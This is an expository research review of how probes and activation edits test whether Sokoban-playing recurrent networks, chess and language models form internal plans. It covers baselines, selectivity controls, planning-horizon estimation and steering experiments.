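Two groups have measured plans improving with extra computation. Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and applied the one-square probes after each of the 15 resulting ticks. Macro F1 rose over these ticks for both labels in all three layers. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found that the box plan decoded from their network became longer and more accurate with extra computation.

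The board does not change during these ticks, so neither a drop in the number of remaining moves nor a static encoding of the position would explain the increase. However, Bush and colleagues trained the probes on activations from the last tick of each move, so some of the difference between neighbouring ticks may reflect activations that the probes had not seen in training. Comparing only every third tick would avoid this. In addition, the score measures agreement with what the agent eventually does, so it would rise just as much if the network were gradually committing itself to a bad plan. The agent solves more levels after thinking steps, which suggests that its plans do get better, but this evidence comes from the agent's play, not from the probe.

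### Unfamiliar boards, other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues also tested the network on boards unlike any it had trained on. The decoded arrows still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes instead of four. More surprisingly, they also did so on boards with no agent, where the network's actions could have no effect. On some of these boards, the routes disappeared after many steps, which Bush and colleagues could not explain. This may be related to the FAR.AI network's loss of solutions during long pauses.

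The boards without an agent bear on whether the network merely predicts the consequences of its moves, since it has no moves to predict there. There is also no behaviour to label, so nobody can say whether the probe is right. Bush and colleagues take the arrows as evidence that the network searches for plans to achieve the goal of connecting boxes with targets. A weaker and safer conclusion is that the network computes routes from the positions of boxes, targets and walls, and does not need to locate the agent first. A fixed procedure for drawing routes between boxes and targets would do the same, whether or not the network represented connecting them as a goal.

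The finding extends to networks other than DRC(3,3). Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks, and in one with nine layers and one tick. Taufeeque and colleagues obtained similar results for DRC(1,1). Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, as did the FAR.AI group, so a decodable route does not require memory or repeated ticks.

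There is much less evidence outside Sokoban. Bush and colleagues probed a DRC trained on Mini PacMan, a small grid version of the arcade game, and call the results preliminary. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban suits both the network and the probes unusually well. A push affects only neighbouring squares, the network keeps a separate memory for each square, and boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route. In a game without these features, the same probes might fail even if the agent planned.

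### AI agents given the same problem

A further check of the probing results came from AI systems in October 2026. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave six language-model agents the Sokoban environment, a trained game-playing agent and the question of whether model-free agents form internal plans. Their system, Station, lets its agents propose their own experiments, run them through a coding assistant and read each other's findings. The language-model agents had no internet access, and the researchers withheld the original paper from them. The agents ran their own probes, generally for concepts similar to those Bush and colleagues had used.

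Du and Chung had divided the original paper into 11 findings. Over three runs, the agents recovered 76% of them on average, including 99% of the four about probing. These four were that the network's internal state contains the future consequences of its actions, that these extend beyond the next move, that they are in the recurrent layers' cell states, and that a probe limited to nearby squares can find them. The agents recovered less of the findings on how plans form (64%) and on interventions (60%), and they did not recover the finding that routes grow from both boxes and targets.

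This is encouraging for the probe results, but it is not a fully independent replication. Chung is also an author of the original paper. That paper came out in April 2025, so it may have been in the training data of some of the language models. Du and Chung don't think this is enough to explain the results, partly because the agents had to support each finding with experiments. A language model did the grading, though its judgments matched those of one of the original authors in 64 of 66 cases. Du and Chung report no probe scores, so we can't tell whether the agents' probes were as accurate as the originals.

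Other automated research systems, given the same materials and at least as much experiment time, recovered between 6% and 19% of the findings. Du and Chung attribute this partly to the systems choosing unsuitable things to probe for early on. Bush and colleagues' weak results when probing for actions a fixed number of moves ahead show how easily that can happen, even when the agent has a plan that can be found.

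## Telling a learned plan from a future the board gives away

When a box stands in a corridor with a single target at the far end, a probe can appear to decode a plan from any activations that preserve the layout of the walls, whether or not the network has worked out a route.

In an open room, by contrast, the agent can have two equally short solutions. Suppose the room is four by four squares, with columns A to D, rows 1 to 4 and a single interior wall on C3. The agent stands on A1, the box is on B2 and the target is D4. The agent can push the box right twice and then down twice, or down twice and then right twice. Both solutions take seven moves, but they put different arrows on the board, with B2 getting RIGHT in the first and DOWN in the second. The room is symmetric about the diagonal from A1 to D4, so the position favours neither route, and a probe that predicts the correct arrows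 must be using information about the agent.

A probe that predicts which of two tied routes the agent will take may only be picking up a habit. If the agent always goes right first when two routes tie, a probe trained on the raw board can learn this too, so the test works only if the agent's choice varies between tied levels. The test is also unreliable when the agent changes its mind. In the level where the FAR.AI agent set off to the right, came back and went left, a probe that correctly read the first choice would have scored lower, because the labels record what the agent eventually did.

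Strictly speaking, the boards determine the future in both levels, because the trained agent that Bush and colleagues studied always takes its most probable action and Sokoban has no chance events. The network computes its activations from the boards it has seen, so they can't contain information that those boards lack. A large enough probe could imitate the whole agent and predict every push from the first board. A control can only measure how much of the probe's work the network has already done, and whether that work looks like planning or just like producing a better description of the board.

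### Rare labels

If the agent will push boxes off 6 of a board's 64 squares, a probe that always predicts NEVER has an accuracy of 90.6% but a macro F1 of 0.19.

Now suppose that three of the six pushes go right and one each goes up, down and left, and that a better probe finds all six squares but answers RIGHT for each. Its accuracy is 95.3% and its macro F1 is 0.33, compared with 100% and 1 for a perfect probe. Its failure to tell the directions apart lowers accuracy by less than five points but macro F1 by two thirds.

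Macro F1 corrects only for how rare the labels are. It gives full credit for arrows in a corridor.

### The raw board

The observation baseline is meant to measure how much can be predicted from the board alone. Given a single square, it can only learn one answer for each of the seven things a square can hold. For box pushes it scores zero on UP, DOWN and LEFT, and 0.31 on RIGHT. It probably answers RIGHT for any box that is not yet on a target, because pushes to the right were slightly more common in the data. The baseline for the agent's steps has exactly the same precision on RIGHT as the one for box pushes, 27.07%. This is consistent with that explanation, because when a square holds a box, the agent's next step onto the square is also the next push off it.

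Bush and colleagues also tried wider patches, up to seven squares by seven. Around a corner square, a patch of that size covers only 16 of the 64 squares, so the baseline's input often leaves out the target a route leads to.

Its more serious weakness is that it is linear, so it adds up a separate contribution from each feature of the board. Suppose a box stands in a room with a north door and a south door, only one of them open, and the target lies behind one of the two. The agent should push the box out only if the open door leads to the target, which is true of two of the four possible boards: north door open with north target, and south door open with south target. Together, these two boards contain one open north door, one open south door, one north target and one south target, and so do the two boards where the agent should not push. Whatever the probe's weights, its scores for the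 two boards in each pair therefore have the same sum, so it can't score both boards of one pair above a threshold and both boards of the other below it. A probe with one hidden layer can separate the pairs.

Sokoban routes depend on many such combinations. Some of the gap between the baseline's 0.52 and the 0.93 of the one-square probe on layer 2 therefore comes from the advantage that any decent set of features has over raw squares. The gap is so large that I don't think this advantage explains all of it, but nobody has measured how much it explains.

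A stronger baseline would be a small convolutional network that takes the whole current board and the last few boards as input, since the DRC also retains information from earlier boards. Researchers could train it on the same labels at several depths. Two or three layers could combine nearby features but not follow a long route, while nine or more could cover the whole board and might learn to solve levels. The depth at which the baseline matched the activation probe would roughly indicate how much computation the DRC had already done. If only a deep baseline matched the probe, that would not be evidence against a learned plan, because the future can be computed from the board in any case.

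### Untrained networks and early layers

Another baseline applies the same kind of probe to a randomly initialized copy of the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used this baseline to test the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. The probe on the trained network predicted the landing square of the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the probe on the random copy.

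This rules out the possibility that the probe works out the answer by itself, or that the architecture alone makes the answer easy to decode. The probe could still be relying on useful learned features that fall short of look-ahead. An untrained network may also be a weak baseline, because fifteen layers of random weights can make a position harder to decode than the raw board. Jenner and colleagues had a better baseline available in the smaller, weaker version of Leela that they used to select difficult puzzles. If a probe on the weaker network's activations also found the later move in puzzles that this network gets wrong, then good chess features would be enough to predict the move.

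In Sokoban, researchers using an untrained network as a control would have to show it boards from the trained agent's games and use the trained agent's pushes as labels. An untrained agent wanders, so its own future is the wrong thing to predict. Bush and colleagues trained probes on copies of the agent from every million steps of early training, but each copy supplied its own labels, so those scores don't provide this control.

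They did report a result that serves a similar purpose. In their nine-layer DRC, which runs each layer once per move, probes can reliably decode box-push directions only in layers 6 to 8 and agent-approach directions only in layers 8 and 9. Probes on the first five layers don't clearly beat probes on the raw board, even though those layers are also trained and receive the encoded board. So the arrows are not a by-product of running a Sokoban position through any trained convolutional layer. Later layers do have access to more of the board and to features built by earlier layers, so the arrows could still come from gradually better features.

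### Random labels

A probe with many weights can memorize its training data. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a paper on language models. The standard example is a probe that predicts a word's part of speech. It could do well just by learning that "walk" is usually a verb. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) describes how to build the control in two steps. One assigns a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary, and then relabels the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" might be an adjective wherever it occurs. The measure is

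$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

The control labels have no connection to grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing. A probe that does well on both the real task and the control task has low selectivity, and its score on the real task is weak evidence about the network.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere, although it can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control is therefore to memorize each word's label, which is not what the real task requires. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on the control labels, 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper traces the problem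 to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels, which is false if the activations identify the word.

In Sokoban, the counterpart of a word could be a pattern of nine squares. The control would assign each pattern a random direction and train the probe to predict it. A probe with 160 weights couldn't memorize thousands of patterns, so it would do badly on the control and have high selectivity almost regardless of what the network represents. This would happen in the corridor too, where the real label is easy to read and the random one isn't. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property. In the corridor they do, but so would the activations of a network that had planned nothing.

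*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a variant that comes closer to the problem. It trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position, but it can't learn what separates successful from unsuccessful states there. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

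The same method would suit Sokoban. One could group all squares with identical surroundings, such as a box with walls above and below and floor on both sides, and shuffle the real labels within each group. Where the surroundings determine the label, as they often do for a wall or an empty corner, shuffling changes nothing, so those squares add nothing to the probe's lead. The lead would come from squares that look alike but have different futures. The method fails if the surroundings are defined too widely, because hardly any two squares match.

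The decoded plans improve over 15 ticks of thinking time, and this is the strictest version of the comparison because the board stays the same. Even so, the improvement could come from the network still filling in its description of the board as information spreads from square to square.

### Small probes and linear probes

Limiting a probe's size also limits what it can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes, and bilinear ones, which multiply the activations of two words, were more selective on parts of speech than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy. On a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence are grammatically linked, the probes with hidden layers were more accurate. They could be made more selective with a small loss of accuracy, though often not with dropout, the most common way to regularize them.

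The danger is greater in Sokoban because a strong probe can solve the puzzle itself. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with a single recurrent layer that runs nine times per move, and it solved 84.9% of unseen levels. A probe of that form would be able to play Sokoban from the raw board, so if it were attached to a network's activations, it could draw correct routes whether or not the network had computed any.

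The opposite extreme is to train no probe at all. Taufeeque and colleagues compared linear probes for the agent's next move with single channels from the network's last layer. For LEFT, one channel had an F1 score of 85.1% and the probe 85.0%; for RIGHT, the channel had 91.7% and the probe 92.2%. The probe can therefore be doing almost none of the computation itself, but these scores cover only the next move, which takes much less working out than a route.

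Restricting the probe to one square's activations has a more limited effect. It stops the probe from combining the activations of several squares, but after nine layers and pooling over the whole board, the activations at one square can already reflect walls and boxes anywhere.

Small linear probes can also miss information that a network stores nonlinearly. Bush and colleagues used linear probes to look for actions a fixed number of steps ahead, so their weak results show only that the network does not store a list of future actions linearly. They acknowledge that assuming linear representations may be too restrictive, in which case nonlinear probes would be necessary.

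*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids choosing one probe size. It scores a probe by how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and this number goes up if the probe needs many weights or examples to get the labels right. In Sokoban, one could compute this score once from the board and once from the activations. The difference would roughly measure how much easier the network has made it to predict the future.

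### Hard levels, later steps and mistakes

Researchers can also choose positions in which the future is less obvious, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with the hard Boxoban levels. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela could solve but their weaker network could not.

Predicting the future from the board takes more computation when a position is harder, but the agent doesn't have more choices. A Sokoban level may be hard just because only one order of pushes works. Every chess puzzle in the set has a single winning first move, and the probe's labels come from the best line of play. The position therefore determines the move two turns ahead, and since Leela solves the puzzle, that is probably also the move it would play. The probe's accuracy can't show whether the probe is detecting Leela's plan or working out the best move from the position.

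Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode. This does not address the problem that the future can be predicted from the board alone, and it may make that problem worse, because by the sixth step some boxes may already be on their way to targets and fewer pushes remain to predict. The early steps are also when the agent most needs a plan. Reporting the score separately for each step, next to a baseline for the same step, would avoid having to choose whether to leave the early steps out.

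Levels the agent fails would make a better test than levels it solves, because in them the agent's route differs from a correct one. After 2 billion training steps, the FAR.AI network still fails 23.4% of medium levels. In these levels, a probe that solves the puzzle itself should draw a correct route, whereas a probe that reads the agent's plan should draw the route that fails. Scoring would have to stop at the push that makes the level unsolvable, because the agent then tends to walk in circles until time runs out, which fills the labels with meaningless steps. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level that seems ideal for this test, in which the network keeps pushing one box onto a target, removing it and putting another box there, although the two boxes need different targets. They don't report what their probes decode in it.

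### Which controls the studies ran

| Control | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues | Jenner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probe on the raw board | yes, linear only | none reported | none in the main text |
| Same probe on an untrained network | none reported | none reported | yes |
| Random or shuffled labels | none reported | none reported | none in the main text |
| Small probe | linear, from 160 weights | linear, with a penalty on large weights | bilinear |
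| Difficult positions | mostly ordinary levels | hard levels | puzzles that a weaker network fails |
| Separate score for tied routes | none reported | none reported | not possible with these puzzles |

Bush and colleagues guard best against mistaking a future the board gives away for a learned plan, because they combine a raw-board baseline with very small probes and measurements on an unchanging board. A nonlinear baseline would do most to strengthen their case. The F1 score of 86.4% that Taufeeque and colleagues report for box directions is harder to judge, because no one knows what a probe on the raw board would score on hard levels, and their only baseline, a constant guess, is for the probe that detects pacing. Their better evidence comes from editing the activations, which tests whether the network uses the box directions.

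A test on tied routes would be fairly easy to set up for Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues have published shortest solutions for Boxoban levels, which their A\* solver found in a few seconds to 15 minutes each on one processor. For the roughly 3,400 hard levels, that is at most about 850 hours of computing, although finding every tied solution would take longer because the solver couldn't stop at the first. It may be harder to find enough tied levels in which the agent doesn't always choose the same route.

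## Measuring how far ahead an agent plans

A probe that predicts a push 50 steps in advance seems to show how far ahead a network plans. But a probe can also predict distant moves that the board gives away, so a more useful quantity is the planning horizon. This is the largest number of steps at which a probe on the network's activations still beats a baseline. Let $S_{\text{probe}}(k)$ be the probe's score on events that lie $k$ steps ahead, and $S_{\text{base}}(k)$ the baseline's score on the same events. Then

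$$H = \max\{\,k : S_{\text{probe}}(j) - S_{\text{base}}(j) > \delta \ \text{ for every } j \le k\,\},$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest lead that counts. Without it, a meaninglessly small lead would count as long as the data set was large enough. Requiring a lead at every shorter distance stops a lucky result at 40 steps from counting when the probe loses to the baseline at 20.

A probe's raw accuracy can overstate or understate how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time at both 5 and 50 steps ahead, while the baseline is right 40% of the time at 5 steps and 88% at 50. At 50 steps, the activations add only 2 points over the baseline, even though the probe is as accurate as it was at 5. Now suppose another probe falls from 80% to 50% over ten steps while its baseline falls from 60% to 30%. The probe's lead is 20 points throughout, even though its falling accuracy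 makes the plan seem to fade.

### Plans without a clock

Counting how many steps ahead an agent plans is easy if the plan is indexed by time, meaning that it lists timed actions such as "in four steps, go left". A plan can also be indexed by square, with instructions such as "from here, push left". For the small board worked through above, the time-indexed plan at the start is right, left, up, up, right, down, down, and the square-indexed plan is the set of arrows in the table.

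If the agent pauses for two steps before it begins, every entry in the timed list shifts two places later, while the arrows stay the same. Arrows therefore suit an agent that sometimes paces, but they don't fully determine the order of moves. At the start of the small level, the agent stands on A3, with one agent arrow leading right to B3 and another leading up to A2. The agent will follow both, but the map doesn't show that it goes right first.

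Bush and colleagues rejected the idea that the agent represents its plan as an action for each future time step, because their probes for its action one to ten steps ahead were barely more accurate than probes on the raw board. They used accuracy here instead of macro F1 because the classes are less unbalanced. The same scores could imply a horizon of ten steps or none, depending on $\delta$.

However, a linear probe is badly suited to following arrows. To read even the next action off the map, it would have to find the agent's square and look up the arrow there, which a weighted sum over all the squares can't do. So the network might still work out the order of its moves as it goes along. The FAR.AI network does this for one move. Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that predict the agent's next action almost perfectly but don't predict later ones well.

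### The 50-step result

In the FAR.AI group's earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues measured how far in advance a probe for a square-indexed plan could predict box pushes. They report that the probe predicts at least 90% of the moves 50 steps before they occur.

If this figure is the share of actual pushes that the probe predicted, as the wording suggests, it leaves out false alarms. A probe that predicted RIGHT for every square would correctly predict every push to the right at any distance. The probe's overall F1 score of 86.4% does penalize false alarms, but it combines all distances, so predictions of distant pushes could still be much less reliable than predictions of near ones.

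Predicting a push 50 steps away also doesn't require working out 50 moves. In the small level, the agent first pushes the second box on move 6, but four of the five moves before that are walking and only one is a push. The network can also keep an arrow once it has found it, because its state persists from move to move. The 50-step figure therefore depends on how early the arrow appears and how long the agent takes to make the push. An agent that wandered around before each push would appear to plan further ahead with the same arrows.

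The pushes that count at 50 steps are also unusual. The group's probing data come from hard levels and leave out the first five steps of each episode. If the curve uses the same data, every push in the 50-step figure happens at about step 55 or later, well after the agent would have finished a typical training level, whose median solution is 30 steps. So nearly all episodes contribute to the near end of the curve, but only long ones contribute to the far end. Some of these episodes are long because the level has a long solution. In others, the agent may have made the level unsolvable, after which it can keep moving until the limit of 120 steps. If it pushes a box back and forth during that time, its pushes may be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to planning.

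The agent also has fewer options late in a level. Once it has placed three boxes, the fourth has only one free target and often only one sensible route to it, which probably raises the score at short distances. Pushes 50 steps ahead are mostly of the boxes that the agent places last. Some of these boxes may stand in a part of the board with only one target and one way to reach it, so their routes would be obvious from the start. Taufeeque and colleagues did not report a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 90% comes from such cases.

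The labels may also exclude some of the hardest pushes. They record only the next push off each square, so the second push off B3 in the small level doesn't appear until the first has happened. If the 50-step curve uses these labels, it leaves out many pushes at squares where routes cross, and those pushes depend most on the order of moves.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the smaller DRC(1,1) network. It predicted box pushes well in the short term but was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe in the long term. This is some evidence that distant pushes aren't obvious from the board, because if they were, the smaller network should have been enough to predict them. But the two probes predict the play of different agents, and the weaker agent may play less predictably, especially far ahead.

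The group also tested range through behaviour. It took the version of its network that can play on larger boards and ran it on square levels with a long but simple zig-zag route. The network solved every level up to 15 squares wide and failed from 16 squares on, however many thinking steps it had. This suggests a limit on how long a route the network can maintain. However, these boards were larger than any it had trained on and the output layers were new, so the limit may be different on ordinary levels.

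### Soon and later

A later paper by Taufeeque and colleagues at FAR.AI shows that the network does contain some information about timing. They studied path channels, which are channels of the network's hidden state whose activation at a square means "move in this direction from here". Without training a probe, they measured how well these channels predict movements at different distances, and divided them into short-term and long-term channels. The short-term channels predict well up to about 10 steps ahead. The long-term ones predict well beyond 10 steps, until the end of the episode.

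The measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a channel is more active at a randomly chosen square where the movement happens than at a randomly chosen square where it doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect channel gives 1. Unlike the 50-step figure, AUC takes false alarms into account, but it can overstate how well a channel locates a rare event. Suppose a box will move right from one of 100 squares in exactly 20 steps, and the channel for rightward moves has an AUC of 0.95. On average, about five of the other 99 squares will have a higher activation than the correct one. A high AUC at 20 steps therefore shows that the channel contains information about the distant move, though it may not be enough to pick out the correct square.

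The two kinds of channel seem to solve the problem of crossing routes. When two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, the long-term channel for the second box's direction becomes active well before the first box has moved. The short-term channel for that direction becomes active only after the first box has gone. The long-term channel then fades, except when the direction is up.

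The network can therefore represent a second push at B3 before the first has happened, which a single arrow per square cannot do. This is closer to a timed plan than the arrows alone. But the switch from "later" to "soon" happens when the first box moves, so it seems to depend on events rather than on a count of steps. If the agent paused, the second push could stay in the long-term channel.

### Language models

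Researchers have also measured planning horizons in language models, mostly by position in a sequence. The closest case to Sokoban is a study of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, navigating text mazes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to predict GPT-OSS-20B's next ten actions from its activations, taken either just before or just after its written reasoning. The score at $N$ is the share of mazes in which the first $N$ predicted actions are all correct.

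The best decoder got the first action right in 66.5% of cases, using activations from after the reasoning. For sequences of five actions, activations from before the reasoning worked better, and 7.3% of the predicted sequences were correct. That is about 75 times better than choosing five actions at random, which would succeed about 0.1% of the time ($0.25^5 \approx 0.001$). But chance is a weak baseline for an agent walking through a maze, because people and programs tend to walk in straight lines. If an agent keeps its direction from one step to the next 70% of the time, a rule that picks a direction at random and repeats it five times would be right $0.25 \times 0.7^4$, or 6%, of the time without using any information about the maze.

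The published scores fit this concern. With activations from before the reasoning, the decoder got the first action right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. This means that when it had every earlier action right, it got each of the second to fifth actions right about 65% of the time on average. The equivalent rate was 68% for the sixth action and 76% for the seventh. A decoder that was reading a plan one step at a time would probably get less accurate with distance. The rising rates suggest that the cases it still had right by then were easy ones, such as long straight paths.

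Arghal and colleagues had the decoder predict all ten actions at once, so that it couldn't build later predictions on earlier ones. It could still infer the direction of travel and predict that direction for several steps. They also argue that if the decoder were solving the maze itself, larger decoders should do consistently better, whereas the two-layer version mostly beat the four-layer one. But with only 3,000 training examples, the larger decoder may have overfitted. A separate probe recovered the maze from the activations with 75% accuracy before the reasoning and 60% after it. The activations from before the reasoning, which gave better long predictions, thus also contained a better map, which the decoder could have used to work out a route. Training the same decoder on the maze itself would show how much this matters.

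On ordinary text, the horizon is short. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained linear probes to predict the token (a word or piece of a word) a language model would generate several positions later. In all three models tested this way, accuracy fell with distance, and by eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token is. The baseline is very weak, which makes the negative result more convincing, because a stronger one could only shorten the horizon. A nonlinear probe might lengthen it.

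Ma and Rui tested probes on a task that requires foresight, completing a rhyming couplet, and used ordinary text as a control. The rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break on average, and probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted a token at the same distance. The model may not have chosen the word by then, because the last word of the first line narrows down what can follow, and a probe could do well just by detecting that word and learning which rhymes are common.

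A long horizon also does not show that the model uses the decoded information. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, it had almost no effect, although probes could decode the rhyme at the line break. Those models relied on the last word of the first line instead.

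### How to estimate a horizon

No study of a game-playing agent has yet compared a curve like the 50-step one with a strong baseline at each distance. Most of what such an estimate needs is already available for Sokoban, and one could make it as follows.

1. Choose the events to predict and the unit of distance. For box pushes, report the distance both in steps and in pushes, so that walking doesn't lengthen the horizon. Include second and third pushes off the same square, with labels that show their order.

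2. Use the same episodes at every distance. To measure up to 50 steps, keep only episodes in which the agent still has pushes to make 50 steps after the first measurement, and predict all of them from the same early moment. Otherwise the curve compares short levels at one end with long levels at the other. Report solved and failed levels separately, and stop scoring failed levels at the push that made them unsolvable.

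3. Fix the amount of computation. In the corridor levels that Bush and colleagues designed, each additional thinking step let the agent cope with about four more squares of corridor. The horizon after one move will therefore probably be shorter than the horizon after five thinking steps, and both are worth reporting.

4. Count false arrows as well as missed pushes. For each distance, this means reporting how many of the pushes the probe found and how many of its arrows came true. An arrow has no date, so its accuracy at a particular distance is undefined unless the probe also predicts roughly when the push will happen. One could ask it to choose between "within 10 steps", "later" and "never", which matches the division between short-term and long-term channels.

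5. Run the raw-board and convolutional baselines on the same positions, and score tied routes separately if possible. A shortest-path rule that sends each box to its nearest free target would also catch many of the obvious routes.

6. Decide on $\delta$ in advance and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, since squares from the same episode are not independent. Ma and Rui took a similar precaution in their patching experiments, where they resampled pairs of prompts instead of individual completions. The horizon is then the last distance at which the lower end of the confidence interval for the probe's lead is above $\delta$, provided that this also holds at every shorter distance.

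7. Change a distant part of the plan and see what happens. If the probe shows a box going left 30 steps from now, edit that arrow to point right, leave the rest of the network alone and check whether the agent pushes the box right when it gets there. The largest distance at which such edits work is a second horizon. It may be much shorter than the first, since the network may store information about a distant push without using it, or may recompute the route before the agent arrives.

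## Editing the decoded plan and watching the agent

A network can represent its future moves for purposes other than choosing a move. The DRC's value estimate, for example, depends on how many steps the agent still needs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the value from activations averaged over the whole board. The probes explained at least 95% of the variation, and the group suspects that they indirectly count the squares the agent will step on. If the network used its arrows only for this count, a probe would decode the route just as well, but changing the arrows would alter the value estimate and not the agent's moves.

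Two groups have edited the arrows in Sokoban networks to find out whether the agent follows them, and they did it in different ways.

### Two ways to change an arrow

Bush and colleagues use the simple edit described in the first section, which adds the probe's weight vector for the desired class to the activations at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

This raises the score for class $k$ by the same amount regardless of its starting value. If the score started far below the others, the edit may be too weak to change the arrow. If it was already the highest, the edit pushes the activations further from their usual values for no benefit.

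Taufeeque and colleagues instead choose the score that the probe should reach and look for the smallest change that gets there. Let $h$ be the activations that the probe reads, $p$ its weight vector for the desired class and $a$ the chosen score. The edited activations $h'$ should be as close as possible to $h$ while $h' \cdot p$ is at least $a$. Moving at right angles to $p$ adds distance without affecting the score, so the best change is along $p$. A step of $t$ times $p$ raises the score by $t\,|p|^2$, and the shortfall is $a - h \cdot p$, which gives

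$$h' = h + \frac{p}{|p|^2}\,\max(0,\; a - h \cdot p).$$

The maximum with zero leaves the activations alone if the score is already high enough.

Take $h = (2, 1)$, $p = (1, 2)$ and $a = 10$. The score is $2 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 2 = 4$, so it is 6 short. Since $|p|^2 = 5$, the step is $6/5 = 1.2$ times $p$, and

$$h' = (2, 1) + 1.2 \cdot (1, 2) = (3.2,\; 3.4).$$

The new score is $3.2 + 6.8 = 10$. Simply adding $p$ would give $(3, 3)$ and a score of 9. The point $(10, 0)$ also scores 10, but it is about three times as far from $h$.

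An arrow has several possible directions, so raising one score may not be enough. Suppose $p$ is the vector for UP and the vector for DOWN is $(2, 1)$. The edit above raises UP from 4 to 10, but it also raises DOWN from 5 to 9.8, so UP leads by only 0.2. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore also set the scores of all the other classes to 0. In the example, UP scores 10 and DOWN scores 0 only at about $(-3.3, 6.7)$, which is almost three times as far from $h$ as $(3.2, 3.4)$ is. The real probe takes 192 numbers per square as input, which makes it easier to meet five conditions at once, but setting all five scores can still disturb the network more than raising one.

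### Sending the agent the long way

Bush and colleagues tested their edit on handmade levels that the agent can solve by a short route or a long one. Without the edit, it takes the short route. In one set of levels, the boxes and targets are all in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by two paths. In the other, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by two routes. Each set has 200 levels, made by reflecting and rotating 25 designs.

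At every step of the episode, the researchers add the vector for NEVER to every square of the short route. They also add the vector for the correct direction to the square where the long route begins, until the agent has stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. The edit counts as a success only if the agent then solves the level by the long route. For comparison, they run the same procedure with random vectors of similar length.

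| Edited layer | Agent routes, probe vectors | Agent routes, random vectors | Box routes, probe vectors | Box routes, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on agent routes. In layer 3, the five sets averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one set must have sent the agent the long way in more than two thirds of the levels. Random vectors probably worked this often because there are only two paths. The edit adds the same vector to every square of the short path, and any vector that makes the agent avoid those squares will send it down the long one, whether or not the network treats that vector as NEVER. The success rates of 90% and above for agent routes are therefore weaker evidence than they look. The box routes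 in layer 3 are more convincing, despite their lower success rate, because random vectors almost never worked there.

Bush and colleagues also tried adding only the direction, without the NEVER part. Success fell for both kinds of route, but much more for agent routes. They suggest that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding squares marked NEVER, and relies on this less when planning where to push boxes. This would also explain why random vectors did better on agent routes in the last layer.

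The strength of the edit matters too. When the researchers multiplied the vectors by a small factor, the edits had little effect. A large factor also reduced success, probably because it pushed the activations to values that don't occur in normal play. Editing two or three squares of the long way instead of one helped when the factor was small and hurt when it was large.

In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the plan decoded after four steps also follows the long way. This is expected on the edited squares, where the probe reads the vector the researchers have just added. The arrows further along the long way are more informative, because the network produced them itself.

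### Making the agent play better

Many kinds of damage could make an agent play worse, for example by taking a longer route, so Bush and colleagues also tried to improve its play. They made 200 more levels in which a hasty push blocks a corridor, like the ones they had used to test thinking steps. The agent solves none of these levels without thinking steps, but it solves the vast majority when given enough of them.

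One edit adds an agent arrow on the target square at the corridor's entrance, pointing into the corridor. Another adds a box arrow that pushes the near box out of the way. The edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, but their success depended on the layer. In layer 2, the agent arrow worked very well, but the box arrow did no better than random vectors. In layer 3, the box arrow worked much better than the agent arrow. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between its planned steps and pushes in layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3.

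The agent arrow is the more interesting edit. It describes a step that the agent will take only after it has dealt with the near box, and it contains no instruction about that box, yet changing it changes what the agent does with the box now. This is the most direct evidence from these experiments that the network uses a later part of its plan to choose an earlier move, as look-ahead requires.

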